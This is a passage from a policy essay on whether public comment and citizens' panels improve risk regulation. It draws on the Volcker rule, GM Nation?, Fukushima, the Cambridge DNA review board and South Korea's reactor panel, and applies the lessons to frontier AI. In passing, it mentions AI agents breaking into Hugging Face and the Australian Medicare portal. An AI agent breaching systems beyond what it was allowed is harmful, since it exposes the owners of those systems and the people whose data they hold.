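Occupy the SEC, an outside group, commented on the Volcker Rule in as much detail as a bank's lawyers might. Its 325-page letter addressed the regulators' questions point by point, according to Truthout's *An Interview With Occupy the SEC About Their Volcker Rule Comment Letter*. The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule* reports that the group grew out of the Occupy Wall Street protests and that its members included former finance professionals and lawyers. They could write in such detail because some of them had worked in the business and no longer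 depended on it.

Such letters are rare partly because courts are more open to a rule's opponents than to its supporters. In a reply to Krawiec's *The Sausage Making of Financial Reform, II* (2011), the law professor Erik Gerding therefore expected supporters to concentrate on embarrassing regulators into acting. The form letters may have been a sensible strategy even though they gave regulators so little information.

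### Was the banking rule better?

Regulators adopted the final rule in December 2013. The Nation's reporter thought it would change banking for the better if regulators enforced it properly. AFR Education Fund (2018), a campaign group, concluded that concessions had let trading banks continue many of their old practices. Both supported a strong rule, so politics alone doesn't explain their disagreement.

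The comments clearly added evidence, but it's harder to say whether they made the safeguards stronger. In 2012, while the agencies were still deciding, JP Morgan lost about $6 billion on trades it had described as a hedge, meaning protection against other losses. The final rule set stricter conditions for hedging. Reformers had also warned about the hedging loophole, so regulators may have learned from the comments how to fix it and decided to do so because of the loss.

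The next administration loosened the rule. Martin Gruenberg was the only board member of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the agencies responsible, who did not support the change. He argued, as quoted by A-Team Insight, that banks also trade for themselves in accounts they don't label as trading accounts. The 2013 rule had recognised this, so the disagreement was about how much of that trading the rule should still cover.

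The financial crisis and the anger that followed best explain why the Volcker rule existed. The change of government best explains why regulators later loosened it. Between those events, public comment had its clearest effect on the arguments about how to distinguish market making from speculation.

### Early duties are harder to undo

The nuclear safeguards lasted better than the chemical ones partly because plants had to adopt them sooner. The NRC issued its orders a year after Fukushima, and operators bought pumps, generators and instruments. When the commissioners voted in 2019, the majority could reduce what the rule required, but operators had little to gain from throwing away equipment they already had.

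Chemical companies had much more to gain from a repeal. The 2017 rule gave them at least four years to comply with its main provisions, and the 2024 rule gave them about three. Each time, a new president took office before the deadline. A company that had expected this might reasonably have put off buying safer equipment and paid its lawyers to comment instead.

Plants need time to rebuild dangerous equipment, and a hurried change can cause an accident. But an agency can set early deadlines for measures that are quick to adopt. The duty to talk to local emergency services, one of the few already in effect, survived the 2019 rollback.

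For frontier AI, a duty to report incidents could start within weeks, but a duty to use outside evaluators might have to wait until there are enough of them. If both are delayed for three years, companies may spend that time waiting to see whether an election changes the rules.

### How much of this applies to frontier AI?

The chemical programme is the least similar to AI regulation in its everyday work. It covers over 11,000 facilities, and most accidents are small, so the agency can learn from them without a catastrophe. Plants also have neighbours who know the local roads and schools and recognise the smell of a leak, while the people at risk from an AI-assisted pandemic don't live near any particular site. But the dispute over worst-case information closely resembles the one over AI test results, and the federal reporting rule for AI developers also disappeared after a change of president.

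Nuclear power is more similar to frontier AI because the worst accidents are rare and the subject is highly technical. The big difference is that the NRC licenses every reactor, employs its own engineers, and could order changes across the industry within a year of a foreign accident. Two of its staff knew enough to challenge the draft in public. An agency without such experts would depend much more on commenters to notice a missing assumption.

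Reactors also change slowly, so a rule published more than eight years after Fukushima could still apply to most of the same plants. An AI rule that took as long would apply to models the agency had not foreseen when drafting it. A dispute like the nuclear one over outdated flood estimates would arise much sooner with AI, so a rule might need to specify when developers must repeat their risk assessments.

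Of these cases, the Volcker rule most resembles frontier AI rulemaking in how companies take part. A few very large firms understood the regulated activity best, had the most to lose and met the regulators most often. Regulators also had to separate permitted conduct from dangerous conduct that looks much the same. A bank that holds a bond may be serving a customer or betting on its price. Similarly, an AI agent that searches a server for security flaws may be working for the server's owner or for a thief.

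Bank regulators had two advantages that AI regulators lack. They could inspect banks' trading records, and they wrote their rules after a crisis in which millions of people lost their jobs or homes. Without such a crisis, an AI agency might receive fewer angry letters, but also less political support when developers object.

An agency writing AI rules could still look for people like the members of Occupy the SEC, such as engineers who have left frontier developers. These engineers know which tests matter and which exemptions a company could exploit. They may also have signed agreements not to discuss their former employers, so the agency may first have to make sure they can legally comment.

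## Does public input inform regulators or inflame fears?

Most of the individuals who wrote to regulators about the Volcker rule were angry, and few offered evidence. Some critics think public input can be worse than useless. They say it attracts frightened people, spreads their fear to others and pushes officials into bad rules. This charge combines three claims:

- People who take part are more alarmed than the rest of the public.
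- Taking part makes people more alarmed.
- Regulators follow the alarm into worse rules.

Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a hearing might attract the most worried people in town but have no effect on the rule.

### Why some risks frighten people more than others

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to rate the risks of dozens of activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) attributes much of the variation in ratings to two qualities of a hazard. People dread a hazard if they can't control it and it could kill many people at once. They also worry about unfamiliar hazards, such as new ones or ones that scientists don't understand well.

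Dread had the most influence on how lay people judged risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 items, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths a technology causes in a typical year. The League members also thought nuclear power killed few people in a typical year, but they expected an accident to be a disaster.

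For rare catastrophes, the lay people may have had the better approach. We can learn little from a typical year about a hazard that does nearly all its damage in one exceptional year. The lay people could still have been wrong about how likely such an accident was or how many people it would kill.

Drawing on the same line of research, Pidgeon (2011) lists other qualities that make a risk more worrying, including an unfair split of risks and benefits, irreversible harm, and a human rather than natural cause. A catastrophe involving frontier AI could have nearly all of these qualities, so the theory predicts that people will find it frightening.

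A new and invisible technology doesn't automatically cause alarm. In January 2004, only 19% of people in a British survey could give any definition of nanotechnology, according to Pidgeon (2004), in *Perceptions and Public Policy*. Of the 172 who could, 68% expected it to improve life over the next 20 years and 4% expected it to make things worse, though these people may have been unusually keen on science.

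### How fear spreads

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why a risk that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern and large economic losses. In their theory, people learn about most hazards from others, such as journalists, campaigners, officials and friends, who choose what to pass on and add their own interpretation. The audience then reacts, perhaps by refusing to buy a product or demanding a new law. Those reactions do further damage and also become news, so the effects can reach people far from the original accident.

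People who pass on information about a serious risk can also make it seem smaller by leaving details out. *Social amplification of risk*, a study of 128 hazard events, found that social processes strongly influenced the damage. But the amount of amplification depended systematically on the characteristics of the risk and the event, so the public's reactions were not just random panic.

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how fear of a risk can spread without new evidence. Suppose a woman says that a waste dump made her child ill. Her neighbour knows nothing about the dump, so he believes her and repeats the claim. The next person hears it from both of them and finds it more convincing, although the neighbour has added no evidence. Other people doubt the story but keep quiet because they don't want to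 seem heartless. As people hear the example more often, they recall it more easily, which makes the danger seem more likely.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately start or encourage this process "availability entrepreneurs". One of their examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to an old chemical dump. Residents' campaigns and news coverage in the late 1970s helped persuade Congress to pass a national clean-up law, and Kuran and Sunstein argue that the fear went well beyond the evidence of harm.

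Public consultation can make this worse if officials mistake repetition for independent evidence. Ten thousand people who write about the same danger may all have heard of it from one news report. But social pressure can also keep people quiet about a real danger. Caviola and colleagues found that people hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters because others may call them alarmist, so a cascade could just as easily convince everyone that a serious risk is silly.

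### What experts may leave out

Many researchers reject the idea that lay people are just bad at estimating risk. Pidgeon argues that disputes about risk also depend on trust, on how institutions have performed, and on local history. In *Understanding Risk*, the National Academies note that people with different values often understand the same risk differently, and that discussion can improve their understanding as well as settle conflicts.

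Consent is one example. A skier may accept a far higher chance of death on a mountain than she would from a chemical plant next door, because she chose to ski. She is making a moral judgement about who may impose risks on whom, which an analyst who counts only expected deaths would mistake for inconsistency. She might also object if the plant's owners profit while her street is exposed to the fumes.

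Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) point out in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* that when the science is uncertain, a decision may depend largely on experts' own values, which are no more valid than anyone else's.

Whether a company can be trusted is partly a question of fact. A safeguard does less good if companies ignore it, so a resident who has watched a company break its promises may know something that an analyst has left out.

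However, some fears depend on simple factual mistakes. An official can often identify these by asking what would change the person's mind. Showing that a laboratory doesn't store smallpox can answer someone who opposes it because he thinks it does, but not someone who objects because nobody asked the neighbourhood.

### Are participants more alarmed than other people?

Britain's "GM Nation?" debate of 2003 is a good test, because its organisers heard from volunteers and also recruited people who had not been active on the issue. The government was deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially, and the dispute was already bitter. Campaigners had attacked trial crops, and the "mad cow" crisis of the 1990s had damaged trust in official advice about food.

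Over six weeks, an estimated 20,000 people went to public meetings, and the organisers received 36,557 feedback forms. They also recruited 77 people from a broad cross-section of the population and divided them into ten discussion groups. Each group met twice, according to Rowe and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators. In the two weeks between meetings, members looked into GM crops on their own and kept diaries of what they found.

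After the debate, the polling company MORI put attitude statements from the forms to a representative sample of 1,363 people. The table compares the form results with the survey results. The form results come from GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), which reprints part of the official findings, and the survey results come from Ipsos' *GM Food*.

| Share who agreed that | Feedback forms | Representative survey |
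|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about the long-term health effects of GM food | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| GM crops could benefit consumers (on the forms, through cheaper food) | 14% | 45% |

The people who filled in forms were more hostile than the general public, mainly because they saw so few benefits. But most people in both groups thought scientists knew too little about the effects on health. If officials had ignored the forms as unrepresentative, they would have missed a worry most of the country shared.

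Outright opposition was probably less common among the public too. On the forms, 54% of people said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. In the survey, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. The questions differed, so the gap between 54% and 36% isn't an exact measure of bias. But Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) compared equivalent answers in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* and also concluded that the forms were not fully representative. They found that many people had mixed feelings, although others were firmly opposed.

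The recruited groups were less certain than the volunteers. Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* explains that they also didn't want farmers to start growing GM crops soon, but preferred delay to a ban. According to the official findings in GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, they wanted more trials, firm regulation and proof that the crops would benefit society, not just producers.

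The biotechnology industry's trade body claimed that cluster analysis showed campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the hostile forms, according to Açık Radyo's *GM crops?*, a reprint of a newspaper article. The chairman of the debate rejected this claim.

Cluster analysis groups people who give similar answers. The official analysis put 47% of respondents in a cluster "implacably" opposed to GM crops and 32% in one "somewhat" opposed, a total of 79%. If the industry got its figure by adding these two groups, it mistook people who agreed for people who had organised. The debate's organisers also checked 200 of the written answers and found only three with the same list of questions. That is good evidence against mass copying, though campaigners could still have encouraged supporters to fill in the forms in their own words.

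A smaller American study also supports the claim that participants are more worried. *Public Meetings and Risk Amplification* (McComas 2003) surveyed people in a rural community in New York State where a landfill was expanding and the authorities were cleaning up an adjacent hazardous waste site. After the first two public meetings, attendees saw greater risks than people who hadn't attended, and had less confidence in the agencies and the company that ran the meetings.

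An agency can't remove this bias just by collecting more comments, since it persisted in Britain even with 36,557 forms. Pidgeon and colleagues recommend a representative survey alongside the consultation whenever officials want to know what the wider public thinks. An agency that mainly wants to find mistakes in a draft has less reason to worry about the bias, because people who are frightened can still identify real mistakes.

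### Does taking part make people more alarmed?

During their two weeks of reading and discussion, the recruited British groups became more concerned about the risks of GM technology and more doubtful that anyone knew its long-term effects on health. But they also became more convinced that it could have medical benefits. If they had simply become more afraid, we would expect them to have become more sceptical about the benefits as well.

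People who become more concerned don't necessarily hold less accurate views. Someone who learns that scientists have found gaps in what they know has good reason to be less confident. The government's science review acknowledged such gaps about GM crops, though it found no verified harm from seven years of people and animals eating them. The study also included only 77 people, and they did their research during a national controversy, which might have made them more worried even without the meetings.

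The volunteers' views seem to have been more settled. About three-quarters of the people who returned forms said the debate had not changed their minds, 15% said it had changed them a little, and 4% a lot. People may misjudge how much their views changed, but these answers suggest that most of the hostility predated the debate.

McComas followed people through several meetings rather than asking them to recall their earlier feelings. After the third meeting, attendees were no more worried than before but found the government agencies less credible. After the fourth, their confidence in the agencies rose, while their view of the risk still hadn't changed significantly. People who stayed away didn't change their views of the agencies or the risk.

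These results count against the idea that each meeting makes people more frightened, but the first two meetings might have done so. McComas's first survey came after those meetings and already showed the gap between people who attended and people who didn't. Alternatively, the most worried residents might have been the ones who came. Trust in the agencies fell and then recovered, but people's sense of how dangerous the waste was didn't change, so an agency that wins people's confidence may still have to answer their concerns about the hazard.

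### The effect on people who don't attend

Far more people read about a public meeting than go to one. Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, gave people invented news stories about a hazard. In two experiments, readers thought the risk was greater when the story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy, even though the information about the hazard was the same.

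If residents who know a site well don't trust the agency in charge, readers elsewhere might reasonably take that as a bad sign, though it's weak evidence because the residents might be angry about something else. So an agency that ignores questions at a hearing could alarm thousands of people who weren't there, and it would be wrong to blame the hearing alone.

The "GM Nation?" debate was noisy, but public opposition to GM food did not rise. In MORI's surveys, 56% of people were opposed in February 2003, 46% in late June, during the debate, and 36% in the weeks after it ended. Support stayed almost the same, at 13% or 14%, so most of the change was towards having no firm view. These were separate surveys that also asked about different subjects, which may account for some of the fall.

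Answers to another question in the same survey seem to suggest the opposite. The share of people who chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale of concern about GM food rose from 37% in July 2002 to 51% after the debate. But concern also rose about two topics that were not the subject of the debate, from 41% to 52% for radiation from mobile phones and from 65% to 76% for radioactive waste. Something other than the debate, such as a change in how the survey led up to the question, probably caused much of the increase for GM food.

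Hearing about a consultation can even make people less worried. *Using Risk Communication to Disclose the Outcome of a Participatory Decision‐Making Process* (Arvai, 2003) reports an experiment about risks in space exploration. People who were told that the public had taken part in the decision-making supported the decisions more than a control group did, and thought the risks were lower and the benefits higher.

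This finding could help regulators who want people to accept a rule, but it is also a little worrying, because consulting the public about a rocket doesn't in itself make it less likely to explode. The lower estimate makes sense only if readers believed that participation had improved the decision, and sometimes it won't have. Arvai warns against using participation mainly to make policies more acceptable, and thinks that better decisions are a better goal. His subjects only read about a participatory process, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have felt if they had taken part in one.

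### Do regulators follow the alarm into worse rules?

The British government did not do what most people who filled in the forms wanted. In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that Britain would oppose the commercial growing of certain GM beet and oilseed rape, but would agree in principle to one type of GM maize. Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, shows that she based these decisions on field trials of how the crops and their weedkillers affected farmland wildlife.

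An opposition politician asked what the point of the debate had been if the government was going to ignore it. Beckett replied that its purpose was to explore people's concerns and questions, and that it had never been a referendum. Rowe and colleagues also concluded that the debate had little influence, since it had no clear input into the policy that followed.

It may have affected the conditions, however. Beckett proposed a legally backed code to limit the mixing of GM and ordinary crops. She also planned to consult on compensation for other farmers, which the GM industry would fund. On the forms, 95% of people had agreed that GM crops could contaminate others. But an official advisory body had recommended similar rules, so the government might have proposed them anyway.

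Three weeks later, Bayer CropScience, the only company with permission to grow GM maize in Britain, abandoned its plans. It blamed government constraints for making the crop uneconomic, according to Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004). Opponents got what they wanted for the time being, even though the government had approved the maize.

Whether this was a bad result depends on what Britain lost. The government's economic study had found that the crops then available offered only small benefits to British farmers, so the country lost little by waiting a few years. It might have lost more from a permanent ban, because later crops could be more useful. The recruited groups' preference for delay and further tests was therefore easier to defend than the ban most people requested on the forms.

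Public fear had more influence outside the consultation. According to the Open University's account, growing concern was largely responsible for Europe's long moratorium on commercial GM crops, which began years before "GM Nation?". Shoppers and voters could influence supermarkets and politicians directly. If the government had cancelled the debate, it would still have faced the protests, and it would have lost the recruited groups' more careful answers.

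Some American evidence suggests that regulators respond to public fears. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 EPA staff compared the risks of 31 environmental problems. They concluded that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the staff's own estimates of risk. For example, the agency put a lot of effort into hazardous waste sites, which worried the public, and less into indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas that the staff thought more dangerous.

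This is a problem for defenders of public input, but it is little evidence about comment periods, because Congress sets much of the EPA's work by law and members of Congress respond to voters. The staff also judged the risks from incomplete data, and may have given too little weight to fairness, since the people who live near a waste site bear most of its risk. The public's priorities led to neglect as well as excessive caution. The staff thought that global warming, among other problems, deserved more attention.

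Research on rulemaking gives little reason to think that letters from frightened people control an agency's decisions. Judge-Lord found little evidence that mass campaigns helped the groups that ran them. The NRC received only 20 submissions on its Fukushima rule, and the commissioners then made the rule weaker than the staff's draft. Fear is more likely to influence rules on frontier AI through an election or a new law after an accident than through public comments.

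### Does the public fear AI more than specialists do?

Americans are much more worried about AI in general than the people who work on it. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that about 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about "the increased use of artificial intelligence" in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public.

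The question was about daily life, so it doesn't measure fear of catastrophe. A person could be more concerned than excited because she expects to lose her job or dislikes talking to a chatbot. An expert could be excited about new medicines and still see a serious chance of disaster.

Many specialists think AI could cause a catastrophe. In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median respondent gave a 5% probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A similar question asked how likely this outcome was to result from humans being unable to control advanced AI systems, and the median answer was 10%.

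Disasters caused by losing control of AI are only one kind of AI disaster, so they can't be more likely than AI disasters overall. The higher median for loss of control shows how much these estimates depend on wording. Most of the researchers whom Grace and her colleagues invited didn't reply, and those who were worried about AI may have been more willing to answer. An expert survey can have the same self-selection problem as a public meeting.

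Lay people's answers can depend even more on the format. For *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about human extinction in two ways. People who had to give a percentage typically answered a few percent. Others saw examples of other rare events and then had to give odds, such as 1 in a million. Their typical estimates were many thousands of times lower. The same public could therefore seem alarmed or calm depending on the question format.

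These surveys don't show whether the public fears an AI catastrophe more than specialists do, because Pew compared the two groups on a broader question, and Grace and her colleagues asked only researchers. A useful comparison would ask both groups about the same outcome and deadline, with the same answer format. It would also need to be recent, because attitudes may have changed since AI agents broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal.

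The contrast between calm experts and a frightened public nevertheless fits AI poorly. If half of the researchers who answered a survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more, a regulator can't dismiss a letter about extinction just because it sounds alarming. She can judge it by its evidence, as she would any other comment. Wiener's argument that people neglect unprecedented risks also remains plausible, since people who tell pollsters they are worried may not act on that worry.

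### When reassurance is the danger

Company input can make regulators too relaxed, for reasons that resemble the case against public input. People who believe a technology is safe are more likely to build a career in it, and their employers profit if regulators agree. These employees also meet officials far more often than worried members of the public do. A company can mislead a regulator without lying by choosing which accurate results to submit, as the earlier example of repeated tests showed.

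The Fukushima disaster shows how serious it can be when a company is slow to tell its regulator about a risk. In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far more than the plant could withstand. Managers asked for further study instead of building a higher sea wall. TEPCO gave the estimate to the regulator on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami hit.

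In 2009, two years before the accident, an outside seismologist, Yukinobu Okamura, warned a government panel reviewing the Fukushima Daiichi plant's safety that a huge tsunami had struck the region in 869. TEPCO's representative played down its importance, and the regulator didn't make the company prepare for a similar one. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament later blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

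Okamura was an expert with access to the panel, so better public access wouldn't necessarily have helped. But a requirement to publish a reasoned answer to his warning would have made it harder for the regulator to postpone the matter. The duty to answer significant comments helps here because it applies even when a warning is unwelcome and comes from only one person.

Officials can also become complacent because they are afraid of frightening people. During the mad cow crisis, British ministers and officials assured the public for years that beef was safe. In 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle, and more than 170 people in Britain eventually died of it. The public inquiry led by Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had believed the risk was remote and hadn't lied, but had been preoccupied with preventing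 an alarmist reaction. The inquiry called the government's campaign of reassurance a mistake.

The campaign also made later warnings about food harder to judge, because people had good reason to doubt official assurances. By the time the government asked about GM crops in 2003, 79% of people in the MORI survey thought organisations separate from government should regulate GM food. An AI agency that hides bad test results to avoid a panic could lose the public's trust in the same way, and people might then not believe it when the results really are reassuring.

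## Do briefed citizens' panels do better than open comment?

Citizens' panels are a better way than open comment to learn what ordinary people would think about a risk if they had time to study it, but a worse way to find the one outsider who knows something the agency doesn't.

### How a panel works

Most organisers invite people at random, then choose from those who accept so that the panel roughly matches the population in traits such as age, sex and education. They often pay members, because an unpaid panel would mostly attract people with free time and a strong interest in the subject.

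Panel members usually receive a booklet with the basic facts and the main arguments before they meet. At the meetings they talk in small groups, with a moderator who is supposed to keep the discussion going without steering it. The groups question experts who disagree with one another. After a weekend, or sometimes several months, the members give their recommendation.

Citizens' panels differ mainly in size and in whether members give a joint verdict. A citizens' jury might have one or two dozen members, who write a verdict together, and a citizens' assembly is a larger version. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, several hundred people discuss an issue but never vote as a group. They fill in confidential questionnaires before and after the discussion, and the organisers report how the answers changed.

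### What a panel fixes and what it leaves

Choosing panel members by lottery largely solves the problem "GM Nation?" had, where feedback forms came from people who already felt strongly. Campaigns can't flood a panel with copies of one letter, and software can't impersonate its members. Because a panel meets for a limited number of hours, a company also can't overwhelm its members with material the way it can overwhelm an agency's staff.

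The lottery doesn't produce a fully representative panel, because people can decline. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) note in *Deliberative Distortions?* that young people, less educated people and those least interested in the topic are under-represented at deliberative events.

A lottery is also a poor way to find rare knowledge. Suppose one adult in 10,000 knows about a particular weakness in hospital networks. A random panel of 471 people has less than a 5% chance of including such a person, and a panel of 40 has a 0.4% chance. Anyone who knew about the weakness could write to an open docket, if they heard about it. So an agency that replaced its comment period with a panel would probably lose comments like the one about scaffolding that corrected OSHA's concrete rule.

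The biggest remaining problem is that the organisers choose the evidence, and panel members depend on them for much of what they know about the subject. Organisers can influence the result by their choice of question, booklet and speakers, even if everything the members hear is true.

Organisers often deal with this by letting the opposing sides write or check the briefing. That works if each side knows what the other has left out, but not if neither side knows a fact, such as the Medicare breach before OpenAI disclosed it. For a panel on frontier AI, the agency would first have to get the evidence from developers, or find evaluators who had seen it and could brief the members.

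### Gene-splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join DNA from different organisms, often inside bacteria. Some biologists feared that a dangerous new microbe could escape. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the Cambridge City Council held two hearings before overflow audiences. On July 7 it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and decided to set up a review board.

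In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen the members. He had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He had also rejected a board of scientists, because scientists were the ones arguing about the danger and he doubted he could find qualified ones who hadn't already made up their minds.

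Sullivan picked nine residents instead. The city's health commissioner was to chair the board. Other members included a businessman and former mayor, a former city councillor, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors, a public health nurse, and an infectious disease doctor. A Cambridge Day retrospective, which counts seven members, reports that none had experience of biological research. They were lay people in that sense, but not a random sample of Cambridge residents.

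The board had more control over its evidence than most panels do. It could ask Harvard and MIT for reports from their safety committees, obtain laboratory plans, and hire its own consultants if Sullivan agreed. Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* reports that Sullivan gave the board two months, but it took more than four. Members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and spent another 25 hours deliberating, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

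The board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead in "P3" laboratories, the second-highest of four containment levels, under the federal guidelines and some extra conditions. On February 7, 1977, the council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. The ordinance included these requirements:

- Researchers at P3 level had to use microbes that met a federal standard for biological containment, as a second barrier in case the laboratory's own barriers failed.
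- Institutions had to train their staff, monitor them for escaped organisms, and investigate and report any unusual illness.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include a community representative with no ties to the institution.
- A new city committee would review proposals, visit laboratories and set up a way for staff to report violations.
- The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories.

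The ordinance also banned experiments that the federal guidelines classed as more hazardous than this. It applied to every laboratory in the city, whereas the guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding.

Daniel Hayes, the former mayor, told The Harvard Crimson that the board's extra conditions came from reports by other groups that had studied the research. But the members still had to decide which safeguards were worth adding, and they seem to have understood them. George Wald, a Harvard biologist and prominent critic of the research, praised how the board had educated itself, and his praise is stronger evidence because he hadn't got what he wanted.

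The case counts against the idea that public input increases fear. Before the board met, a narrow majority of the council had voted to halt the riskier work, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci wanted a permanent ban. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that even he eventually voted for the ordinance.

It is harder to say whether the board judged the danger correctly or just heard better speakers from one side. Cambridge Day says that the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument, but that the existing data also supported them. The federal government relaxed its guidelines over the following years as scientists became less worried, so some of the board's conditions may have been unnecessary, though they were much less of a burden than a ban would have been.

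The arrangement also lasted. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still provides for the oversight committee, under a new name. By contrast, the EPA's chemical safeguards changed with each new president.

### Two part-built reactors in South Korea

President Moon Jae-in of South Korea took office in 2017 after promising to cancel two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Builders had already completed 28.8% of the work, and the public was divided (Isozaki, 2018, *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*). Moon's government set up a commission to ask a citizens' panel whether to cancel the reactors. In the meantime, the operator stopped building for three months, which it expected to cost about $88 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

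The commission surveyed about 20,000 people and invited 500 of them to join the panel. Participedia, an online collection of case studies, reports that 478 came to the orientation in September and 471 took part in the final vote. Each member received a 70-page book with four chapters. The commission wrote two, on the process and on nuclear power in general, and each side wrote one making its own case. The members then met for three days in October.

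The commission asked about the reactors in several surveys. The last one ended with a straight choice between resuming and stopping.

| Survey | Resume building | Stop | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before the commission chose the panel | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Third, at the start of the final meeting | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| Final choice, at the end of the meeting | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

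Support for the reactors seems to have risen by 23 points, mostly because undecided people made up their minds. Among people with an opinion, 57% wanted to resume building in the first survey and 59.5% did at the end. Some members may have switched sides, but the switches nearly cancelled out. An ordinary poll would therefore have shown which way the public was leaning.

Unlike a poll, the panel gave the government a decision from people who had studied the question. It also gave a fuller answer than yes or no. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) reports that a majority wanted both to finish the two reactors and to reduce the country's use of nuclear power. Isozaki found that members cared most about safety but didn't think the country could switch to other sources immediately. Japanese newspapers nevertheless reported the result as a rejection of Moon's plan to phase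 out nuclear power.

Moon accepted the recommendation two days after the commission announced it, although it meant breaking his promise. Very few of the comment periods described earlier changed a government's main policy like this. But he might have welcomed the panel's recommendation as a way out of an expensive promise.

Some critics objected to the question. A commentator in The Dissolve's *Nuclear Twins Born Out of a Wrong Question* thought Moon had used the panel to end the controversy, and pointed out that a democratic process doesn't guarantee the best result. A choice about two reactors already more than a quarter built is also narrower than a choice about how much nuclear risk the country should accept. The members gave their views on the wider question only because the commission also asked about it.

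Matsui (2020) reports that support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly in a deliberative poll Japan held in 2012, the year after Fukushima. Deliberation evidently doesn't always make people more favourable to a technology they fear. The Japanese participants were considering energy targets for 2030, so they didn't have to weigh the cost of abandoning two part-built reactors.

### Does discussion make people more extreme?

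Discussion can make like-minded people more extreme, which should worry anyone planning a panel. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people from two Colorado cities discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Residents of Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, met in separate groups. After talking, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative.

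Researchers call this group polarisation. People in a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the view they already hold, and they may also want the others' approval. A panel of people who already feared AI could easily become more afraid, whatever the evidence, and a panel of AI enthusiasts could become complacent in the same way.

Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues looked for group polarisation in 21 deliberative polls with more than 5,700 participants. They put each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted a group as polarised on an issue if its average moved towards the nearer end. For example, a group that started at 0.7 would polarise by moving to 0.8 and moderate by moving to 0.6.

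Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue, the groups polarised 45.4% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected by chance. On average they moved towards the middle by 0.022. People did change their opinions, with the average person's answer shifting by about 0.2, or most of a step on a five-point scale. Luskin and colleagues also found that groups moved towards the views of men, or of richer or better-educated members, a little less than half the time.

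The two findings are compatible because the experiments formed their groups differently. A deliberative poll draws a random sample and then assigns people to groups at random, so most groups include people who disagree. Luskin and colleagues think two other features help. Members don't have to reach agreement, so they have less reason to give in to an emerging majority. Moderators also discourage them from announcing which policy they support and steer them towards discussing what each policy would do.

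This explanation is plausible, but researchers have done little to test the features separately, as Luskin and colleagues acknowledge. Fishkin also has an interest in the success of a method he developed. There is strong evidence that polarisation isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence on how to avoid it.

Many panels lack at least one of these features because their members have to produce a joint recommendation. The Cambridge board was unanimous, but without private surveys from before and after, we can't tell how much of that came from the evidence and how much from a wish to agree. The Korean commission's private questionnaires showed that two in five members still wanted to stop the reactors.

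An agency writing a rule on rare catastrophes should want to hear about that kind of disagreement. People are reluctant to warn of such risks, so a panel member who thinks the others have overlooked an unlikely accident may not want to hold up a consensus. She can explain her worry in a confidential questionnaire without having to face the others.

People in mixed groups can still change their minds a lot. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes "America in One Room", a deliberative poll of more than 500 voters in which Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that many of these Republicans had worried about crime and unpaid taxes, then learned that undocumented immigrants commit few crimes and pay significant taxes.

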